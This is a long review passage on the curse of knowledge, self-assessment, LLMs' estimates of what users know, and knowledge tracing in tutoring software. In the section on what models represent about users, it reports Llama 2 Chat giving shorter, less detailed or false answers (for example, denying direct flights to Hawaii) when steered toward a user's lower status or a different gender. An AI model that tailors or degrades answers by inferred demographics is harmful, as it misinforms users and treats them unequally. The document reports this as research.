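Tutors' overestimates fit a wider pattern called the curse of knowledge, in which people who know something overestimate how many others know it. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, measured this bias as people learned. They gave 131 students 40 trivia questions. After each question, the student saw the correct answer and estimated what percentage of other participants would know it without having studied it. The students went through the set three times. A separate group of 100 people, who answered the questions without help, provided the true percentages.

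| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the student answered correctly | 43% | 81% | 88% |
| Average estimate for others (true average 44%) | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Correlation between estimates and true difficulty | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

As the students learned the answers, they overestimated other people's knowledge more and became slightly worse at telling easy questions from hard ones. But most of the overestimate was there from the start, and it grew by only about three points as the students went from 43% to 88% correct. Round 1 doesn't show what people would estimate if they didn't know the answers at all, because the students had already seen each answer before making their estimate.

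In an account from 1999 that Herppich and colleagues use to explain their results, the psychologist Raymond Nickerson proposed that people build a picture of someone else's knowledge in three phases. A database consultant talking to the owner of a small firm might go through them like this:

1. He starts from his own knowledge, and so assumes that she knows what an archive is.
2. He adjusts for the kind of person she is. Few shop owners have managed a database, so he decides to explain the term.
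3. He adjusts again for what she says and does. If she asks whether archived records will still appear in searches, he learns something about her in particular.

Errors arise when the later adjustments are too small. This would explain why tutors who know blood circulation well think their pupils have a correct model of it.

Tullis and Feder's results point to a different cause. Before people learn an answer, their own difficulty with the question is a useful clue to how hard others will find it. Once they have learned it, nearly every question feels easy, so their own experience no longer helps them tell which ones are hard. The students relied less on that experience as they learned, but they had nothing better to use instead. When the researchers reduced that reliance experimentally, the students' estimates didn't improve.

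The two accounts suggest different remedies. If people adjust too little, warnings should help, but Tullis and Feder cite studies in which neither explicit warnings nor financial incentives reduced the bias. If people lack clues, more evidence about the other person should help, which fits the finding that tutors who only prompted their students diagnosed them better. Yet the German tutors had a whole session of dialogue and still overestimated their students' understanding, so evidence alone may not be enough if the tutor doesn't ask for the right kind or has no attention left to interpret it.

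The size of the bias depends on the task. *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007) reported that adults who knew how an event had turned out were worse at reasoning about what someone who didn't know would believe. According to the encyclopedia article *Curse of knowledge*, later studies with larger samples found an effect less than half as large. There is separate evidence for the bias in trivia estimates and tutoring, and it was large in the German study.

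### People's judgements of their own understanding

People often judge their own understanding poorly, even though they have direct access to their own thoughts. In a typical experiment, people read several texts, predict their score on a test of each, and then take the tests. Researchers then correlate each person's predictions with that person's scores. Hildenbrand, Sarmento and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptual Overlap Among Texts Impedes Comprehension Monitoring*, cite an average correlation of about 0.27 for adult readers from earlier reviews. At that level, a reader picks the better understood of two texts roughly six times in ten. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap Between Comprehension and Metacomprehension*, call learners "strikingly poor" at judging their own comprehension.

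The figure is lower than the 0.58 for teachers, but the two aren't directly comparable. Teachers compare students whose knowledge of a whole subject may vary widely, whereas readers compare how well they understood a few short texts. Those differences in understanding are smaller, and a short test measures them less reliably.

People often judge how well they understand material by how easy it is to follow. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites experiments by Koriat and Bjork in which people were strongly overconfident when material felt fluent. A clear explanation feels easy because the writer has already worked out the hard part, so readers may not notice that they couldn't have worked it out themselves.

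Trying to explain something can show people that they understand it less well than they thought. In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth (2002), people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and locks, wrote a detailed account of how each one worked, and then rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, although nobody had taught them anything or told them they were wrong.

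The least competent people would overestimate themselves the most even if self-estimates had no connection to ability, so their large overestimates are weaker evidence than they seem for the popular claim that they are the worst judges of themselves. In the best-known study, by Kruger and Dunning in 1999, the bottom quarter of students placed themselves at the 62nd percentile on average, about 50 points too high. If every student had guessed the 62nd percentile regardless of ability, the bottom quarter would still have overestimated by about 50 points, and the top quarter would have underestimated by about 25.

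In *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, Hu and colleagues (2025) combined data from 2,406 people who had predicted which items they would remember. They even found that better learners were slightly worse at telling the items they would remember from those they wouldn't, because they remembered many that they had expected to forget. This complicates Person and colleagues' explanation of why strong students more often said they didn't understand. Some of those students may have noticed real gaps, and others may have understood more than they thought.

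### Self-assessment when AI does part of the work

People can mistake an AI system's fluent explanations and finished answers for their own understanding. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. The participants scored about 3 points higher than a norm group but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and less accurate in judging how they had done.

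This was an error about a joint score, not about one's own knowledge. Someone whose AI solves all 20 problems can correctly predict a score of 20 and still be unable to solve any of them alone. Better AI could therefore improve people's estimates of their scores without improving their estimates of what they know. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) makes the related point that two people can produce identical work with AI but differ radically in how well they understand it, and so in their ability to find its errors.

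Tests taken without help measure what people know more accurately than their own judgments do. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites an experiment in which students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model did worse on a later exam without it, and didn't recognize the decline.

People also misjudge how much they will rely on AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants used AI on simple tasks significantly more often than people had predicted for themselves, with no evidence that it saved them time or effort. Because the study compared group averages, it shows that predictions were too low on average, but not how well any individual could predict.

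*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports small to moderate declines in the accuracy of people's self-judgements when they routinely hand work to AI and seldom check their own thinking. Because the review was designed to collect negative effects, it can't show how common they are. AI use may plausibly hide gaps in understanding, and some experiments support this, but the evidence is more limited than the decades of work showing that people judge their comprehension poorly without AI.

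### Self-ratings as a test of AI

Users' ratings of their own understanding are easy to collect, but they can be a poor test of an AI's estimates of that understanding. Suppose a person reads a set of explanations, and her self-ratings have a correlation of 0.27 with her test scores, as in the reading experiments. If an AI's predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with her self-ratings, their correlation with her test scores could be anywhere from −0.36 to 0.79. It will be about 0.22 if the AI has learned nothing about her understanding beyond what the ratings contain.

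Using self-ratings as the truth can also make the better system look worse. An AI that predicted this reader's self-ratings perfectly would score 1, although its predictions would correlate only 0.27 with her test results. An AI that predicted her test results perfectly would score 0.27 against her self-ratings, and the researchers would reject it.

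## How well language models judge what people know

Knowledge-tracing models need graded answers, and self-ratings require people to stop and rate themselves. An LLM can estimate what people know from text they wrote for other reasons, such as messages to colleagues. If those estimates were accurate, an assistant could adapt to people without testing or questioning them.

### Expertise from workplace messages

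Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026), in *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, tested whether LLMs could infer what people know from one company's Slack workplace chat. The data covered more than seven years and included 27,188 messages and 43 users. Seven LLMs processed the messages in sections and listed the technologies, methods and concepts that came up for each person. They scored each term 2 for strong evidence that the person knew it, 1 for some evidence and 0 for too little. The researchers averaged the results across chat channels. Twenty-seven of the users then rated their own knowledge of the listed terms from 0 to 100, without seeing the models' estimates.

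| Model | Mean absolute error | Median error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.1 | 15.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.7 | 16.5 | 31.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.7 | 25.0 | 34.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0 | 25.0 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5 | 32.7 | 28.5 | 42.3 |
| o3 | 32.7 | 28.5 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o | 33.4 | 30.0 | 41.8 |

Watanabe and Ishimaru don't report a base-rate baseline, but the last column allows a rough estimate. Root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared error. A program that guessed the average rating for everyone on every term would have an error equal to the standard deviation of the ratings. If the ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100, that error would be about 29, almost the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash's 28.5. If they clustered around a typical value, guessing the average would have produced a lower error than every model. GPT-5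 could have done better than guessing the average only if the standard deviation was above 42, which would mean that people rated themselves close to 0 or close to 100 on nearly every term.

This comparison is a little unfair to the LLMs, because they weren't given the average. Some of their error may come from using the scale differently from the participants. A model could do this and still rank people correctly, but the researchers report no correlations that would show whether this happened. The scale can also cause errors, because a 0 means that the messages contain too little evidence, but the scoring treats it as an estimate of little knowledge. For example, an engineer who has used a database for ten years and mentions it only in passing would get a low score.

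The participants had each sent between 3 and 10,819 messages. Gemini 2.5 Flash made large errors on people with very few messages, but above that minimum its errors were no smaller for people who had written ten times as much. Watanabe and Ishimaru suggest that much of the extra text is acknowledgements, small talk and scheduling, which contain little evidence of anyone's expertise.

Some of the 21-point error may also come from the participants' self-ratings rather than the model, because people can misjudge what they know and may mean different things by a rating of 70.

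### Novices and experts in conversation

For *RecQuest*, Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2026) recorded 515 conversations between people and an AI shopping assistant. Each participant read a short story about a need, such as photographing birds in flight at a nature reserve, and had to find the one product that fitted it best. Before starting, participants rated themselves as novices, intermediates or experts on that kind of product and took a true-or-false test of 30 factual statements about it.

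The self-ratings correlated only weakly with the test results. Kostric and colleagues trust the test more, because people who scored as experts on it found the right product more often than those who scored as novices (40% against 36%), while self-described experts found it less often than self-described novices (36% against 44%). They call this reversal compelling evidence that overconfidence masks incompetence. But the groups had only about 100 to 170 people each, so chance could explain either gap. A better reason to prefer the test is that its questions are about the subject itself.

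The researchers then labelled the bottom fifth of test scores "novice", the top fifth "expert" and the rest "intermediate", and had several models guess the label from the conversation. The table reports macro-F1, which weights performance on the three labels equally. The last two rows are calculations that assume the test conversations had the same mix of labels.

| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
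|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained on 310 of the conversations | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, given three examples | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to list the user's technical phrases first | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, given no examples | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Always "intermediate" | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Random choice | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The most accurate model, a small text classifier called ModernBERT, would probably have done better by ignoring the conversations and always answering "intermediate". It already leaned heavily toward that answer, which training for accuracy encourages when the clues are weak. Suppose the word "autofocus" is twice as common among experts as among intermediates, and half as common among novices as among intermediates. Someone who uses it has a 36% chance of being an expert and a 55% chance of being an intermediate, so "intermediate" is still the best guess. "Expert"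 would become the best guess only if the word were more than three times as common among experts as among intermediates.

The resulting classifier tends to miss the people who need different treatment. Reporting its probabilities instead of its labels would preserve more information, since a probability of 36% is well above the usual 20%.

The clues were weak. Experts mentioned more technical features per conversation than novices (9.0 against 6.8), but they also said more about how they would use the product (5.4 against 4.6), and their messages were longer. Technical features made up a similar share of what each group mentioned (63% for experts and 60% for novices). Much of the difference therefore comes from experts writing more, which talkative novices also do. Kostric and colleagues acknowledge that personality and command of the language could produce similar patterns.

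### Who knows what in a story

Stories can give more direct evidence of what someone knows than vocabulary does, because a reader can often work out what a character knows from what that character has seen and heard. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether LLMs do this. In one story, Mark throws a stick for his dog. The dog stops in the bushes beside an injured person, but Mark notices only that the stick hasn't come back. The model has to predict whether Mark will look for his dog or call for help. The correct answer is that he will look for his dog, because he can't know about the injured person.

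The first task had 500 such questions. The second used 1,000 longer stories, and in half of them a character acted on information they couldn't have had. The model had to decide whether each story was consistent. Guessing would score 50% on either task.

| | Choosing the next action | Judging consistency |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 57% |
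| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 51% |

Newer models did better, but progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 was slow. Stronger models have come out since. Longer reasoning barely helped GPT-5, which chose the right action 57% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and 58% at its highest. On the second task, some models strongly favoured one answer. GPT-4o accepted 92% of the sound stories but caught only 10% of the flawed ones. Gemini 3 Pro caught 86% of the flawed stories but also rejected 72% of the sound ones.

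Telling the models to pay attention to what the characters knew helped much more than extra reasoning. When Yang and colleagues added this instruction, accuracy on the first task rose by about 15 percentage points on average, and the best model reached 85%. A model that reaches 85% after one reminder can evidently take into account how people's actions depend on their knowledge, so the researchers' conclusion that LLMs don't yet understand this seems too strong. But the model often fails to do so without the reminder, which is still a serious fault in an assistant, since few users would think to give one.

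Older tests didn't reveal this weakness because they asked directly what a character believed, which reminded the model to consider it. GPT-5.4 scored 90% on one such test, a set of short stories. *PICTURE* (2026) builds the reminder into a prompt that has the model write out which events a character does and doesn't know about before it answers. The prompt includes rules for working this out, such as that people who leave a room no longer hear what others say there.

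The human scores come from only two people, who answered 50 questions on each task, so the true figure for the first task could be several points lower, but not by enough to close the gap. A bigger limitation is that these tests mostly treat exposure to information as knowledge. Under the rule about rooms, the owner of the small firm knows that the deletion is permanent because the assistant told her. A model could apply that rule perfectly and still not notice that she had skimmed the message.

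### Following two people through a task

People leave much unsaid in real conversations. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, used six recorded dialogues in which one person searched a building for boxes while a partner elsewhere gave directions from an incomplete map. After each of 1,142 utterances, an observer had to update a record of what each person believed (including what they thought the other believed), wanted and had agreed to do.

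Two people who could watch video from the searcher's head camera produced the reference record. Three LLMs and two people without the video had only the words to work from. The table shows how often their records differed from the reference.

| Type of error | People without video | o3-mini | Gemma | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief or goal without evidence | 233 | 645 | 446 | 1,510 |
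| Partners given contradictory beliefs | 958 | 181 | 813 | 931 |
| Missing update | 383 | 394 | 1 | 930 |
| False belief | 3 | 18 | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 1,577 | 1,238 | 1,265 | 3,396 |

By these totals, two of the LLMs did better than people, but LLMs also counted the errors. Each model marked its own record, and Claude marked the people's. When Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked the first dialogue by hand, 88% of the errors o3-mini reported were real, compared with only 52% of those Claude reported in the people's record. If only confirmed errors count, the people made 98 in that dialogue, Gemma 147, o3-mini 155 and Claude 383. Even this ranking is uncertain, because a lenient marker may have overlooked errors.

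The most consistent difference is in the first row. All three LLMs credited the partners with beliefs and goals that nothing in the reference record supported, and did so far more often than people did. A model might record that the searcher now intends to follow the director's instructions when neither partner has indicated any change. The study didn't include newer models, so it can't show whether they still make this error. An assistant that makes it will tend to assume that a user has understood an explanation as soon as it has given one.

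### What people in general find hard

An assistant that knows little about a user can fall back on what most people find difficult. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 21 models estimate how hard students would find exam questions whose difficulty was known from real students' answers. The questions came from the US medical licensing exam (667), Cambridge tests of English reading (793) and the SAT, a US college admission test (2,723). The models were given each question with its correct answer. The scores are rank correlations, where 1 means the model put the questions in the right order of difficulty and 0 means its order was unrelated to the true one.

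| Model | Medicine | English reading | SAT reading and writing | SAT mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Average of all 21 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

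Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for teachers' ratings, a model with a correlation of 0.28 orders about 59% of pairs of questions correctly by difficulty, and one with a correlation of 0.44 orders about 65% correctly. The leading models also underestimated how hard the questions were for students, and their estimates bunched at the easy end of the scale.

The models' estimates agreed with each other more than with the students' results, so a second LLM's estimate is weak confirmation of the first. On SAT mathematics, the best single model scored 0.56, and averaging the estimates of the best 14 raised the score to 0.66. In medicine, where few models did well, adding other models to the best one made the estimates worse.

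Li and colleagues attribute this to the curse of knowledge. They treated the 21 models as a class of students and used the Rasch model to calculate how hard each question was for the models. In medicine, more than nine in ten models could answer 70% of the questions in the hardest third for students. A model that can answer nearly every question has few errors of its own from which to judge difficulty, like the people who had learned the answers to Tullis and Feder's trivia questions.

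But up to about the level of GPT-4.1, more capable models tended to give better estimates of difficulty. Llama 2 7B answered only 23% of the SAT mathematics questions correctly, and its estimates of how hard they were were almost useless. The curse of knowledge could at most explain why the improvement stopped at around GPT-4.1's level.

The models' difficulty estimates were also only weakly related to their own mistakes. On average, a model rated a question it had answered wrongly as harder than one it had answered correctly only 56% of the time. For GPT-5, the figure was 67%. These results may understate what the models could do, because they could see the correct answers when they rated the difficulty.

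### Playing a weak student

If models overestimate what students know, one remedy is to have the models role-play weaker students. Li and colleagues had each model answer the exam questions as a weak, average or strong student, without describing what such a student would know or get wrong.

Telling the models to play a weak student had almost no effect on their accuracy. On the medical questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 93.9%, and GPT-4o's rose from 95.2% to 96.0%. Li and colleagues argue that the models' tendency to give correct answers overrides the role, so the models can't keep their own knowledge out of their answers.

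Another possible reason is that the role is vague. Real students make particular mistakes, such as thinking that the longer of two decimals is always larger, and telling a model to play a weak student doesn't specify which mistakes to make. When Berthon and van der Schaar described simulated students' misconceptions to GPT-4o, it predicted the students' answers almost perfectly, so it could work out the effects of a gap in knowledge once it was told what the gap was. Li and colleagues note that examples of real students' errors might improve the role-play.

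Playing a single student role was also unreliable for estimating difficulty, improving some models' estimates and worsening others' with no clear pattern. But when the researchers averaged each model's estimates across the roles, the mean rank correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.35. GPT-4.1's correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.51 and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47.

Averaging can help even if none of the roles resembles a real student, because errors that differ from one estimate to the next partly cancel out. Suppose k estimates each have a correlation of r with the true difficulty and a correlation of c with one another. Then:

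correlation of their average with the true difficulty = r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × c))

With four estimates, r = 0.34 and c = 0.36, this gives 0.47, which is GPT-5's result. If this explanation is right, asking the same question four times in different words might work as well as the role-play. The gain would also be limited, because averaging can't remove an error that all the estimates share. If they all overestimate students' ability, the average will too.

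Exam answers don't show whether a language model imitating a student thinks like one. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) used recordings of ten students talking through chemistry problems while working with a tutoring program. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 what a student had just said and told it to continue as a novice would.

The model's continuations were much longer than the students' and followed far more smoothly from what came before. After one student said only "Two atoms", the model began, "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step", and worked through the whole problem. Real students left thoughts unfinished and changed direction. Giving the model the full problem and the tutor's feedback made its continuations even smoother and therefore less like a student's.

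GPT-4.1 also forecast whether each student would get the next step right. Students succeeded on about 36% of steps.

| | Given only the student's last remark | Given the problem and feedback as well |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast chance of success | 69% | 83% |
| AUC of those forecasts | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy when asked for yes or no | 54% | 53% |

Always predicting failure would have been 64% accurate. The extra information slightly improved the model's ability to tell easy steps from hard ones, but it made the overestimate worse. This may be because a complete problem statement makes the solution easier for the model to find, but not for the student.

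LLMs can underestimate students as well as overestimate them. GPT-4o mini, for example, predicted too many wrong answers on the Eedi records. Giving a model the usual success rate might correct much of either error, but it wouldn't help the model distinguish one student from another.

### What models represent about their users

An LLM may treat users as more or less knowledgeable without stating an estimate of what they know. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such estimates inside Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model from Meta. As a model processes a conversation, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from these activations.

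GPT-3.5 and Llama wrote 13,900 artificial conversations because the researchers had no real ones labelled with user attributes such as education. On artificial conversations not used in training, the education probe was 96% accurate at distinguishing users with some schooling, a high school education or a college education.

The researchers then tried the probes on 19 real users. After six turns of conversation, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. All 19 users had at least a college degree, 11 were women, and almost certainly all fell into the "adult" age group (18 to 64), so a program that described every user as a college-educated adult woman would have been right about 86% of the time.

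Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found a similar weakness in the results on artificial conversations. A classifier that only counted short sequences in the text, without looking inside the model, was 92% to 98% accurate, compared with 94% to 98% for the probes. The artificial users had been written to reveal their attributes, so the classifier could identify them from the words alone. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy does not show whether Llama represents these attributes internally.

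In another experiment, Chen and colleagues altered Llama's activations to push them towards a high or a low level of education and had it answer 30 questions each way. GPT-4 matched the answers to the right level in all 30 pairs. This is better evidence that Llama's activations affect how it addresses people of different education, but it doesn't show that Llama judges real users' education correctly.

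The changes affected the content of answers as well as simplifying their wording. When the researchers set a user's socioeconomic status to low, Llama stated there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before. In the user study, one participant found that changing the education level or socioeconomic status made an answer much shorter. Three got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. The probes were also less accurate for women (59% over all turns) than for men (70%).

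These judgements are about groups, and even a correct one can be a poor guide to what an individual knows. A firm's owner may have a doctorate in history but never have restored a database record. If an assistant shortened its warning because she seemed educated, or left out the details because she seemed uneducated, it would be acting on her apparent education rather than her knowledge of databases.

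Probes for an actual skill also have problems. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes probes that estimate language proficiency from learners' essays. Probes trained on one collection of essays failed on others. They may have picked up features of a particular collection, such as its topics or usual essay length, instead of proficiency. Estimates of expertise based on writing style run the same risk. A database engineer who writes short messages in her third language could look like a novice, and someone who pastes in a chatbot's technical vocabulary could look like an expert.

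## When tutoring systems act on their estimates

Tutoring software has acted on its estimates of students' knowledge since the early 1990s. A small error may do no harm when the software only predicts a student's next answer, but the same error can lead the software to end her practice on a skill she hasn't learned.

### Deciding when to stop practice

In mastery learning, students practise a skill until they have learned it, then move on. Tutors that use BKT usually move a student on when they estimate at least a 95% chance that she has the skill. Under-practice means stopping before she has it, and over-practice means setting more exercises after she has it.

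One wrong BKT parameter is enough to cause either error. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 36% of students already know a skill when they start, and that the true guess, slip and learning probabilities are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10. The table shows how the tutor's guess value affects what happens to a student who answers every question correctly.

| Guess value in the tutor | Right answers before practice ends | True chance that she has the skill |
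|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (too low) | 2 | 88% |
| 0.30 (correct) | 3 | 96% |
| 0.50 (too high) | 5 | 99.7% |

With the lowest value, the tutor estimates a 98% chance that a student has the skill after two right answers, but about one in eight students who pass this way lack it. With the highest value, the tutor assigns two exercises that few students need.

### Slow and fast learners

Corbett and Anderson found that their programming tutor gave students who made few mistakes more exercises than they needed. These students did better on the test than the tutor had predicted. Students who made many mistakes got more exercises than the others, but still too few.

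Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, used simulated students to show how this happens. Slow learners had a 5% chance of learning the skill from each question, and fast learners had a 30% chance. No student had the skill at the start, and the guess and slip probabilities were both 0.20. They then fitted a single BKT model to a mixed group of 200 students, which gave a learning probability of about 10%, too high for the slow learners and too low for the fast ones.

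Suppose a student gets the first four questions right. The mixed model estimates a 97% chance that she has the skill, so her practice ends. The true chance is 99% if she is a fast learner but only 84% if she is a slow one, because a slow learner is less likely to have learned the skill so soon and more likely to have guessed.

The next table shows how 5,000 simulated learners of each type fared under five rules for ending practice. Extra questions are those they answered after they had learned the skill.

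| Rule | Slow learners moved on without the skill | Fast learners moved on without the skill | Extra questions, slow | Extra questions, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One BKT model for everyone | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| A separate BKT model for each group | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Three right answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five right answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |
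| Additive factor model | 0.2% | 0.02% | 19.4 | 9.7 |

Even a failure rate of 5.5%, close to the 5% that a 95% threshold allows, adds up over a course. If the same rates applied independently to 20 skills, only 32% of slow learners would learn all of them, compared with 94% of fast learners.

The rule of three right answers in a row has no learning parameter, yet it works less well for slow learners than the mixed BKT model does. On average, a slow learner answers 20 questions before learning the skill and a fast learner answers about three, so the slow learner has far more chances to get three in a row by luck first. Requiring a longer streak makes this less likely, but it also means more practice for everyone. Even when Khan Academy required ten right answers in a row, students who had needed more problems to get there were more likely to get the next one wrong.

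Adaptive practice was still much fairer than giving every student the same number of questions. With a fixed amount of practice, students would have had to answer about 46 extra questions on average for the gap between slow and fast learners to be as small as it was with the mixed BKT model.

The additive factor model treats learning as gradual. For one skill, its formula is:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + γi))

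Here θ is the student's starting level, γ is how fast she learns and i counts her practice questions. Doroudi and Brunskill re-estimated θ and γ for each student after every answer, so the model didn't have to assume that she learned at the average speed. The table gives only modest support for preferring this model, because requiring five right answers in a row protected slow learners almost as well, with half as many extra questions.

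The additive factor model's advantage was much clearer in a second simulation, in which students learned gradually. The mixed BKT model ended practice when slow learners had a 49% chance of answering the next question correctly and fast learners had a 60% chance. Fitting separate BKT models to the two groups changed these figures to 45% and 56%, which left the gap at 11 percentage points. With the additive factor model, both groups reached about 96%.

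BKT failed here because the model was misspecified, with no way to represent a half-known skill. As a result, its fitted slip values fell between 0.41 and 0.45. A slip value of 0.41 means that students who have mastered a skill are predicted to get 41% of questions wrong, so failing half the time counts as little evidence against mastery.

The second simulation favoured the additive factor model in two ways. That model had generated the students' answers, and its rule, unlike BKT's, required an estimated 95% chance of a right answer. The simulation therefore shows how badly BKT can fail, but it doesn't establish how well the additive factor model would work for real students.

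### Gaming, hints and carelessness

Students can also answer in ways that misrepresent what they know. Gaming the system means using the software's feedback to get through exercises without working them out, for instance by trying every option until one is accepted. Hint abuse means clicking through the hints until the last one gives the answer.

The effect on the estimate depends on how the tutor scores answers. If it gives credit for an eventual correct answer, a student can earn it by trying all four options. Many versions of BKT avoid this by counting only the first attempt and treating a request for help as a mistake. With the example values, a student who opens the hints on every question stays at an estimate of about 0.11, so the tutor keeps setting exercises. These waste her time if she has the skill and is merely impatient. If she lacks the skill, the estimate is reasonable, but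 she may just game the additional exercises if they are of the same kind.

Careless slips also cause over-practice. In the earlier example, a student rushed a question and got it wrong, and the tutor's estimate fell to 0.41 when it should have been 0.79. She would need two right answers to pass the threshold from 0.79, but she needs three from 0.41. The mistake therefore adds one unnecessary exercise, and a student who is often careless will keep getting extra ones.

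Simple scoring is almost useless for estimating what students know in programming courses. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues, describes a Python course in which students could submit each program as often as they liked. First attempts usually failed, often because of typing errors, and students had to succeed before they could continue. Scoring only first attempts or only final attempts would therefore give almost everyone the same result.

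Some students resubmitted after trivial changes, so counting submissions didn't solve the problem. Chung and colleagues had an LLM count only the submissions that changed the program's logic. They used another LLM-based score to separate students who asked the course's chatbot for explanations from those who asked for answers. They report that these signals tracked progress more precisely than conventional measures.

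### Right answers from a chatbot

A chatbot can distort a tutor's estimates even if it supplies only some of the answers. Suppose students get half their answers from a chatbot that is always right and work out the rest themselves. With the example values, a right answer should raise the estimate from 0.36 to 0.46 before the learning step, but a tutor that doesn't account for the chatbot raises it to 0.64. Wrong answers remain as informative as before, because they come only from the students' own work.

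Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for signs of such help in records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require students to manipulate a graph on screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

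On a college placement test, the same shift toward faster work appeared only when nobody was supervising, which suggests that students had not simply become more efficient. The researchers also examined randomly assigned questions on material that students were supposed to have learned already. The odds of a right answer on word problems, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% under supervision and rose by 85% without it. For a question that 60% of students used to get right, that would mean a fall to 53% with supervision and a rise to 74% without it.

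The data are consistent with a supervised decline of anywhere from 2% to 44%. The study didn't observe AI use directly, and the study times and test results came from different groups of students. Four of the five researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS. Still, it is hard to think of a change in teaching that would make students worse at word problems when supervised and better when unsupervised. Rismanchian and colleagues warn that tutoring systems may credit students with knowledge they don't have, though they didn't measure how often this happens.

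Asking students whether they used AI may not help much. Rismanchian and colleagues summarize an earlier study of 70 undergraduates on a philosophy course, in which between 41% and 70% had left most of the work to a chatbot at least once. More than half of those with clear signs of AI use denied it. Problems that are hard to paste into a chatbot offer some protection, but this protection weakens as AI systems learn to read images and operate a browser.

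### High scores with help, lower scores without it

Randomized trials can estimate what the same students would have learned without AI, which field records can't show. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised and then took an exam without books or computers. Each exam question closely resembled a practice question.

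During practice, one group had only its textbook and notes. A second had "GPT Base", which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had "GPT Tutor", which had the solutions and common mistakes in its instructions and gave hints instead of answers. In the table, each GPT group's score is the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of that group's tool.

| Group | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
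| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

The textbook group did worst in practice but did better on the exam than the GPT Base group and as well as the GPT Tutor group. Both tools narrowed the gap between weak and strong students during practice but not on the exam, so practice scores became a poorer guide to who needed help. Students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly believed they had done better on the exam.

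Bastani and colleagues found that the most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" When they sent that message themselves, the model gave the correct answer only 51% of the time. A newer model that made fewer mistakes would raise practice scores further but might not teach students any more.

Adults learning on the job can show the same pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers, and some had an AI assistant that could write the correct code at any time. On a quiz without AI immediately afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner,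 a difference that could be due to chance.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four who left everything to it averaged 39%, and the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. But these groups were tiny and participants chose their own approach, so the more capable engineers may have asked better questions.

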